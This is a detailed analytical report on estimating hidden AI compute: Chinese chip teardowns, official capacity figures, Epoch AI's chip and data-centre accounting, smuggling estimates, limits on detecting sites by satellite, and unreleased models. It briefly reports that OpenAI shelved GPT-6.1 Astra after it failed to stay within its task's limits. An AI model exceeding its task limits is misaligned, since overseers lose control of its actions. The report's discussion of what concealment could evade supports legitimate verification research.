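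In December 2025 TechInsights reported that SMIC had made the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones on a newer process, N+3. This process was denser than SMIC's 7-nanometre processes but clearly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

| Product | First known sale or delivery | Finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVa mining chip | July 2021 | SMIC, 7 nm | about a year |
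| Mate 60 Pro | August 2023 | SMIC, second 7 nm version | about a week |
| Ascend 910B | 2023 | TSMC die | about a year |
| Ascend 910C | first half of 2025 | TSMC die, South Korean memory | several months |
| Mate 80 | November 2025 | SMIC, N+3 | a few weeks |

The delay seems to depend mainly on how easily outsiders can buy the product. Anyone could buy the phones in a shop, but Huawei sold its accelerators mostly to Chinese data centres, whose owners had no reason to send one to a Canadian laboratory.

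These discoveries showed that China's lag was shorter than outsiders had thought, not that China had a secret lead. TSMC had started making 7-nanometre chips in volume in 2018, about three years before the MinerVa chip. TSMC started 5-nanometre production in 2020, and SMIC had still not matched that density more than five years later, so by this measure the lag had grown.

A teardown also cannot show what share of the chips on each wafer work, what they cost or how many the factory has made. Finding a TSMC die in one Ascend processor does not prove that every Ascend has one.

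### The secret lithography machine

SMIC is behind TSMC largely because it cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind for printing circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and American pressure has kept them out of China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can print finer patterns than they were designed for if the factory exposes the same layer several times.

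Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a prototype EUV lithography machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. According to two people with knowledge of the project, former ASML engineers had finished it in early 2025 by copying ASML's design. It filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. The first public report appeared less than a year after the prototype was finished.

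Reuters' sources also described the secrecy. They said recruits received identity cards in false names and buyers obtained parts through intermediaries. They also said a camera filmed each desk while about a hundred recent graduates took lithography machines apart and reassembled them.

But some traces of the project were already public. In March 2025 a research institute in Changchun offered lithography specialists "uncapped" salaries on its website. Reuters reported that the institute had helped get the prototype's optics working. A team led by ASML's former head of light sources filed eight patents on EUV light in 18 months. From these traces, readers could confirm that China was serious about EUV, which was already known, but not that a machine existed. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

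The account rests on anonymous sources, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters. In October 2026 Richard Yu of Huawei told foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date, according to the Russian news report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Yu's statement confirms the effort but not the particular machine. He also said Chinese chipmakers were still using DUV. Huawei expects to reach a density comparable to a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, partly through a circuit design it calls Logic Folding. The Mate 90 phones, which it presented that month, already use a version of this design.

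ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. The Shenzhen project would need to do the same in about five years to meet even the later date. It can copy a working machine, which ASML could not, but its engineers have had trouble getting mirrors and lenses as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

In autumn 2026, a startup working on another Chinese EUV project showed a prototype light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. The Russian report *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) notes that the startup claims more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous operation. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes South Korean professors who suspect that such announcements are meant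 to weaken export controls and attract funding. Experts there doubted that China would have a viable machine within ten years. Their scepticism about the light source seems justified, but a trade-fair exhibit is poor evidence about what a different team has built in secret.

Companies can also keep their work on older technology undisclosed. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun mass-producing DUV chipmaking machines. The company had no website and had disclosed nothing about its operations, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, but corporate and recruitment records showed that it shared an address with a known lithography startup. It reportedly planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and the machines still needed testing.

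### The 1,882 exaflops

In April 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced that the country's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 exaflops at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The South China Morning Post calculated that this was more than 6,000 times the capacity on the TOP500, in an article that appeared as The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026).

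The 6,000-fold comparison is with China's own machines on the list, not with all 500. Dividing the official figure of 1,882 exaflops by 6,000 gives about 0.31 exaflops, a plausible total for the old Chinese systems still listed in November 2025. The official figure is only about 100 times the total for the whole list.

Part of the gap comes from the number format. Xataka's *China acaba de situarse segunda en capacidad de computación inteligente*, a Spanish report on an official document, gives China's capacity at the end of 2025 as 1,590 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. The Star estimates that the ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops equals roughly 120 to 230 exaflops in the 64-bit arithmetic used by the TOP500, a reduction by a factor of 8 to 16.

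Another part comes from unlisted supercomputers. OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and LineShine, which was not yet on the list in April, add about 4.5 exaflops to the 0.31.

| | Exaflops | Times the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Official total, 16-bit | 1,882 | 8 to 16 |
| The same hardware, 64-bit | 120 to 230 | 25 to 47 |
| Listed machines plus the three unlisted ones | about 4.9 | 15 |
| Listed machines only | about 0.31 | |

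The factors multiply to about 6,000. The number format and the unlisted supercomputers each account for a factor of roughly 8 to 16. The remaining factor of 25 to 47 probably comes mostly from AI data centres, which few people would expect to find on the TOP500. A third exascale machine and the smaller systems on China's domestic list would reduce that remaining factor slightly.

The Star's converted figure may also be too high. Nvidia's A100 does 16 times as many 16-bit as 64-bit operations per second, which would give about 120 exaflops. But the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, does about 148 times as many. If all the hardware were like the H20, the official total would be only 13 exaflops, less than three times the capacity of the known supercomputers. The real stock is a mixture, so the true figure is probably between the two. The 6,000-fold gap is therefore very weak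 evidence of a "dark pool" of secret machines.

If accurate, the official total is still a useful estimate of AI hardware. An Nvidia H100 does almost exactly a thousandth of an exaflop with 16-bit numbers, so 1,882 exaflops correspond to about 1.9 million H100s.

| Date | Official capacity, exaflops |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 |
| September 2025 | about 1,050 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 |
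| June 2026 | 2,185 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 |

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the first figure, 788 EFLOPS, and states that it refers to 16-bit numbers. *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports growth of 177 percent in the year to June 2026. This matches a rise from 788 to 2,185 EFLOPS, so the ministry has probably kept the same number format. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports growth of 146 percent in the year after September 2025, which gives the figure for that month.

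The December figure looks inconsistent with the others, because it implies that China added about 540 exaflops in one quarter and only about 290 in the next. The National Data Administration published it, while the ministry published the 2026 figures, and the two bodies may count differently. Local governments may also be tempted to report idle or unfinished capacity because, according to Tao, Beijing encourages them to build ahead of demand.

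The total also doesn't show how the chips are divided up. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* reports that the country had 42 large AI clusters at the end of 2025, and Xataka says the official document calls them "ten-thousand-card" clusters. If each had 10,000 chips as fast as an A100, they would supply about 130 exaflops, or 8 percent of the official total. Either some of the clusters have far more than 10,000 chips, or most of China's AI chips are in smaller installations. The official figures don't show which is true, and the difference matters to anyone looking for a hidden AI project.

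## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared data centres since 2023

China's government publishes a total for the country's AI computing capacity, but there is no official total for the world. The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that works out how many AI chips companies have sold, who owns them and which buildings house them. Any chips it can't account for could in principle belong to a covert AI project, a large development effort whose existence or computing power somebody deliberately hides.

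### Counting from the factory or from the accounts

An AI chip needs silicon dies from an advanced factory, fast memory, and a packaging plant that can join the two. The number of finished chips cannot exceed the smallest of these three quantities:

- w × d × y / s, where w is the number of wafers, d the dies on each wafer, y the share of dies that work and s the dies in each chip
- p, the number of chips that the packaging plants can handle
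- m / h, where m is the number of memory stacks and h the stacks in each chip

In an invented example, a factory processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, and 70 percent of the dies work. That gives 42,000 good dies, enough for 21,000 chips with two dies each. The packaging plants can handle 20,000 chips, but the memory makers deliver only 144,000 stacks. At eight stacks per chip, the industry can finish at most 18,000 chips. If the known products account for 15,000 of them, up to 3,000 may have gone to a buyer nobody has identified.

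This kind of accounting suits AI chips because few companies supply the parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging, while only three companies produce the memory. But outsiders rarely know how many wafers or memory stacks each customer has bought, so Epoch AI mostly infers chip numbers from financial figures.

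Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data explains how the institute uses the company's comments to investors to divide this revenue among chip models, then divides each part by an estimated price to estimate how many chips were sold. The result depends heavily on the price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That would be five million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000.

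Sales figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025 provide a partial check on Epoch AI's model, although Epoch AI also took them into account when it set its Hopper prices. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped four million Hoppers outside China by October 2025, along with six million of the newer Blackwells. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the second figure amounts to three million chips. The model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total was close to Huang's in number of chips but about 7 percent too low in computing power, because a Blackwell has about 2.5 times the computing power of a Hopper.

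To add up different chip models, Epoch AI converts them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. It divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, so a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI acknowledges in *AI Chip Sales* that peak speeds are an imperfect guide to real performance, and most of its estimates have 90 percent ranges in which the top is about twice the bottom. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable. For Google's chips, Epoch AI has to combine the earnings of Broadcom, which supplies them, with an estimate of what they cost to produce. It is least confident in its estimates for Amazon.

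Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data describes the next step, dividing the chips among owners. Nvidia regularly tells investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half divides among them. Microsoft's estimated share in 2025, for example, was about 21 percent of the total. Epoch AI assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to the companies that designed them.

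CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, discloses enough for a separate estimate of its chip count. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts (MW) of capacity, or 1,472 watts per new GPU, and ended the year with 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW. Epoch AI used figures like this to convert the company's later power capacity into chips. At typical rental prices, the estimated chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

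### The unattributed chips

Epoch AI's first total for the world's AI compute, in January 2026, was just over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By the spring the total, which included sales to the end of 2025, had reached about 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten divide that total as follows.

| Owner | Millions |
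|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 |
| Others | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which would make the total about 20 million. The unit matters when looking for hidden hardware, because a million H100-equivalents could be only 400,000 Blackwells.

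The *unattributed chips*, those that Epoch AI has not traced to a named company, therefore come to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Most are probably not hidden. Dozens of smaller cloud companies own AI chips, and Nvidia earned about 15 percent of its data-centre revenue in 2025 from government-backed projects in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. Tesla alone has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents.

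Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace much of the remainder, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They don't show how they arrived at a million, and the data are hardly good enough to support it. The remainder is the difference between two large estimates, so a small percentage error in either can change it a lot. If the true total were 10 percent higher and the named companies' holdings were correct, the unattributed chips would rise from 4.5 million to 6.5 million. The real error may be smaller, because Epoch AI calculates many of the holdings as shares of total sales, so a mistake in the total would change those holdings too.

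Accounting mistakes can also inflate estimates of how many chips exist. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the institute had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which made the category about one million H100-equivalents too large until April 2026. The error was as large as the entire stock that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

Some chips are also missing from data centres because they haven't arrived yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming that installation takes three months. Nvidia held another $21 billion of inventory, which the ownership figures leave out. An investigator who compared sales with working data centres would therefore find a gap of about four million H100-equivalents even if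 nobody had hidden any chips.

However, a covert project could rent chips that belong to a named company, and Epoch AI tracks who owns a chip, not who uses it. Its *AI Chip Owners* counts the chips OpenAI rents as the property of companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. If a government secretly rented computing power from a large cloud company, the chips it used would be among the 15.7 million. The number of unattributed chips therefore limits only what a project could own without a named company's help.

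Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so companies must have added about 13.5 million H100-equivalents that year. It also reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, companies would add about 34 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the total to more than 50 million. Even if the unattributed share stayed the same, the unattributed stock would grow to about 12 million.

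### Smuggled chips

Some chips have certainly reached owners who don't appear in the accounts. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several groups have tried to estimate the number of chips that smugglers have brought in anyway.

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
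| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first range comes from *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The agreement among the three sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

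Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the same flow at both ends. At the export end, it adds up the chips in criminal cases and news investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusts this figure:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected

If half of the 300,000 reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. That total rises to 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent, and falls to less than 190,000 if they detect 80 percent. Epoch AI considers all of these detection rates plausible. Its central figure of about 25 percent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

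Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged chips. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of hardware to a front company, but explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case came from the same kind of subtraction that Epoch AI uses worldwide. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI considers it possible that none did.

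At the Chinese end, the institute multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Researchers can observe this market because selling the chips is legal inside China. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

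The export calculation gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the Chinese calculation gives 700,000. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both rely partly on the same news reports and may count some of the same chips.

The world total already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them. Most are probably among the 3.36 million H100-equivalents listed under "Others", and Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips is about a fifth of that number. Counting them under China would raise its stock at the end of 2025 from 1.12 million to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese government's figure for that date, 1,590 exaflops, corresponds to about 1.6 million H100s. The two totals probably don't cover exactly the same hardware, so their agreement may be partly luck. Even so, they are close enough that there is little sign of a huge Chinese stock missing from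 both.

The smuggling estimates show that hundreds of thousands of chips can change hands without being recorded under the right owner, but not that any one buyer has collected that many. One seller described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips.

### Sizing a data centre from its cooling towers

Sales counts don't show where the chips are, so Epoch AI looks for the data centres that house them. The *Methodology* for its data-centre research describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image: large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

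Analysts can also estimate a data centre's computing capacity from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how their cooling capacity depends on features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model estimates that the towers can remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit for the building gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so

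144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts = about 212 MW

The image and the permit therefore agree within 1 percent.

The building's computers must use somewhat less than its cooling capacity of 210 MW, because power supplies and lighting also produce heat. For a company like Google, Epoch AI assumes that the whole building uses at most 1.2 times as much power as the computers. The cooling capacity should lie between the computers' power use and the whole building's, so the computers can use between 175 and 210 MW. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per GPU, that would be enough for about 120,000 to 140,000 H100s. Google mostly uses its own TPUs, so a better estimate would require knowing which generation it had installed. Epoch AI usually infers this from which chips the company was buying about three months before the building opened.

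Few sites match as closely as Omaha. Epoch AI thinks its estimate of a site's power supply for computing is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. It adjusted the model using some of the same sites on which it measured the errors, so estimates for new sites may be less accurate. Its first estimate for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

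Other documents can correct such mistakes. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit often lists their number and the power each produces. Epoch AI compared six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They put the power for each building between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The same method works abroad, but with fewer documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company statements and the efficiency of Huawei's chips to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. The largest known site by computing power, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI. Chinese substations are often indoors, which hides part of one of the three distinguishing features.

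### How much of the world's hardware has a known address

Before it studied buildings this way, Epoch AI used public reports of large AI supercomputers to build a database of GPU clusters. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI* (2026) cites the institute's estimate that this data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total performance. Coverage of China was a particular problem. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treated Epoch AI's Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of a chart of planned clusters.

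Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located data centres with about three million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the 20.2 million sold. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the later one is a share of the chips in operation rather than of all chips sold. The earlier three million would have been 19 percent of the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025, so most of the increase must have come from adding sites and from construction at sites already listed.

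The increase also shows why trends in such a database can mislead. If coverage rises from 19 to 46 percent, the recorded total more than doubles even if nobody installs a new chip.

In late November 2026 the database contained 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing. The largest sites have roughly 800 to 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If that ratio holds for the rest, the 96 sites would have about 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in total. At 46 percent coverage, the world total in operation would be about 26 to 39 million.

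More than half of the world's AI hardware could thus still be in unknown locations, but much of it probably belongs to companies that are not trying to hide it. Epoch AI starts with the largest sites and mainly includes those that opened in 2024 or later. It notes that data centres below 100 MW could together provide significant computing power.

The method's main weakness for finding a covert project is that Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and existing databases, none of which would mention a secret site. It has sometimes found sites without such a report. While looking for one of Meta's data centres in Ohio, its researchers noticed others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, but these were in a business park that the researchers had a reason to examine.

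### How small a site satellites can find

A search of a whole country would need software that can examine millions of buildings. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built an image classifier for this purpose in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

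The test is encouraging, but the sample was small. If it contained 20 sites above 10 MW, for example, a classifier that finds only 86 percent of such sites would still find all 20 in about one test in 20. A classifier that finds half of the small sites would miss all four in about one test in 16. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit may be well below 10 MW. Such a test can also use only data centres whose locations are already known.

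False alarms are another difficulty. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of ten million buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms. Somebody would have to check each one using other evidence.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis can show that detection is possible at 10 MW but can't establish the smallest detectable site. Their better evidence for a limit near that size comes from cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks unusual. The table gives their limits for sites that nobody has tried to hide.

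| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | many large units | high |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers | fairly high |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | low |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning | almost none from images |

Deliberate concealment makes data centres of every size harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

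Electricity records are similarly less useful for finding small data centres. An AI data centre uses a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. An agency with access to the records could investigate that many, though it would also have to exclude cryptocurrency mines and some factories. But a 0.1 MW data centre uses about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

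These limits depend on chip efficiency, because satellites detect heat and equipment rather than computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, which gives about 10,000 at a 10 MW site. At Abilene's current efficiency, a site of that size would already have more than 12,000 H100-equivalents, and later chips will provide more computing power with the same cooling.

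A site of a given size also matters less as the largest sites grow. Epoch AI reports that 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site was a world record in September 2024. By November 2026, Colossus 2 was more than ten times that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than the table suggests, because they have informants, intercepted communications and better satellites than the public has.

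### Could a government have a secret accelerator?

All these estimates cover only chips that companies sell or announce. Epoch AI counts chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. If a government had designed its own accelerator and kept it secret, the chip would appear neither in the 20.2 million nor among the unattributed chips.

A chip's design could stay secret for some time. Google used its first TPU for a year before announcing it, and the NSA's WindsorGreen became public only because someone left the documents on an open drive. A contract chipmaker has to see the circuit layout but doesn't have to publish it. It may not know who will use the chips, either. TSMC apparently didn't know that its dies would end up in Huawei's accelerators.

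A chip factory would be much harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could secretly build a plant for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. China's experience supports them, since outsiders have used teardowns and press reports to follow its years of effort to build an independent chip industry. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that if Huawei had made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, their combined computing power would still have been about 5 percent of Nvidia's. The think tank was arguing for continued export controls, and SMIC has since moved to a denser process than the 7-nanometre one the paper described. But the gap is so large that neither point changes the conclusion much.

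A secret accelerator would therefore probably have to come from a known factory, and whether outsiders noticed would depend on the quantity. With 42 good dies per wafer, as in the earlier example, 10,000 single-die chips would need about 240 wafers, a trivial order for a large plant. A million chips would need about 24,000 wafers and, at eight stacks each, eight million memory stacks. The buyer would have to compete with Nvidia and Google for this supply, and both would have reason to ask who was taking it.

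It is less clear what a government would gain. In 2015 the TPU was about 15 times as fast as a GPU at inference, but companies now design their best GPUs for AI and spend heavily on improving them. A secret team using the same factories would be unlikely to get far ahead on the general task of training AI models.

Secret hardware is more plausible for a narrow task. Taalas needed only a small team to make its HC1 chip, which is fast because it runs a single model. An intelligence agency might want such a chip to transcribe or translate intercepted messages with the same model for several years, much as the NSA's Harvest computer searched them for words in the 1960s. A few thousand chips could be enough, and an outsider would be unlikely to notice an order that small.

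Governments' open purchases of commercial accelerators are some evidence against a larger secret programme, since an agency with plenty of excellent accelerators of its own would have less reason to buy them. This evidence is weak, because the agency might keep its own chips for a few classified jobs and still need Nvidia's for everything else.

A secret chip would also make the limits estimated from satellite images less reliable. If it were ten times as energy-efficient as an H100 at its particular task, a 10 MW site could do as much of that work as 100,000 H100s but would look from above like a site with 10,000.

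## Unreleased AI models and the possible size of a hidden project since 2020

Knowing the location of every AI chip would not reveal what people were training on them. This mattered less in 2020, when developers usually described a new model's size, data and training in a paper. Developers now publish much less of this information, and they sometimes use a model themselves for weeks or months before anyone else can.

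### What developers publish about a model

In May 2020 OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The paper gave the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) as 175 billion and the amount of training text as 300 billion tokens. It also listed the number of layers, the learning rate and the proportions of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles in the data. Readers could check the *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations, with a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

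6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23

The paper's own figure was 3.14 × 10^23. OpenAI withheld some things, including the model and the contents of two collections of books. But a company with enough chips could build a similar model from the paper, as Meta did in 2022.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* treats this as the historical norm in the American AI industry. Its other example is from 2022, when Google published scaling laws, which relate a model's capabilities to its size, data and training compute. The paper urges employees of the leading companies to press their managers to share such information again.

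OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, data and training compute, citing competition and safety. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, 67 times as many as GPT-3, and that xAI's Grok 3 took about 4 × 10^26. The largest published estimate for a known model seems to be about 5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives for Grok 4, released in July 2025. There seems to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026.

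Developers now publish system cards, which mainly cover a model's abilities and dangers. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The GPT-3 paper discussed misuse only briefly, so readers in 2026 learn more than its readers did about what a new model can do, but they learn less about how the company made it. The technical details are more useful for estimating the power of a hidden project, because they show how much hardware a given ability requires.

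Without a parameter count, outsiders have to work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × time × utilisation

Epoch AI puts Grok 4's hardware at about 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, meaning that the training run achieved 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, about 5 × 10^26 operations would have taken 145 days. That is plausible, but the errors in such estimates multiply. Overestimating the number of chips, the training time and the utilisation by 50 percent each makes the estimate of total computation 3.4 times too high.

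Independent testers don't always get the details either. When METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks at four leading companies, it could only ask questions obviously connected to the risk that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes. It could not simply ask for a detailed description of their training, and the companies could redact any of their answers.

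### How long models stay inside the company

Companies rarely announce when their employees start using a new model, so the available dates usually give only a minimum for the time between first use and release.

| Model | Earliest known date | Later public step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, training finished | March 2023, release | 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026, METR's test | 8 May 2026, METR's result on its public chart | 5 to 10 weeks |
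| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, OpenAI's warning about it | 3 September 2026, start of release | at least 27 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026, first claimed result | none by 6 October 2026 | still open |

The row for Claude Mythos Preview shows the delay in publishing a test result, not in releasing the model. METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. A reader who relied on METR's chart in April would have been slightly behind the state of the art.

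According to Reuters, OpenAI warned in August that it could not rule out a "critical" level of capability in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders therefore knew about Astra nearly four weeks before anyone could buy access to it. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims leading results in cybersecurity, but the version on general sale refuses advanced requests in that field, so a customer who tests it will underestimate what OpenAI's own staff can do with the model.

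OpenAI has advertised the results of its mathematics model without releasing the model. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, from The Next Web, reports that the company had used the same model a month earlier for a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so outsiders can confirm those theorems without access to the model. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even a correct proof doesn't show how much computing it took, how many other problems the model failed to solve or how much people helped.

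A company may also hold back a model because it doesn't work well enough. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task. OpenAI then had a model that was more advanced than its public products but that it did not trust.

The gaps listed in the table are short compared with the leads of the secret codebreaking machines. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier models grows about fivefold each year. At that rate, training compute grows by a factor of 1.3 in two months and 2.6 in seven months. But the table has the same selection problem as the history of secret machines, because it can't include a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

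Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide some evidence of how long an advantage lasts after release. Epoch AI's comparisons have put the best open models a matter of months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model that is good at step-by-step reasoning, appeared in January 2025 and roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. If OpenAI had used o1 internally for two months before showing it, its lead would have been six months from first use.

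This delay can't show how long a company could stay ahead with a model that it never released. Developers of open models can query a released model, train their own on its answers and see which abilities are possible. Without that access, they might take much longer to match a secret model. Test scores can also understate the gap in ability between an open model and a released closed one if the open model's developer has trained it for the tests.

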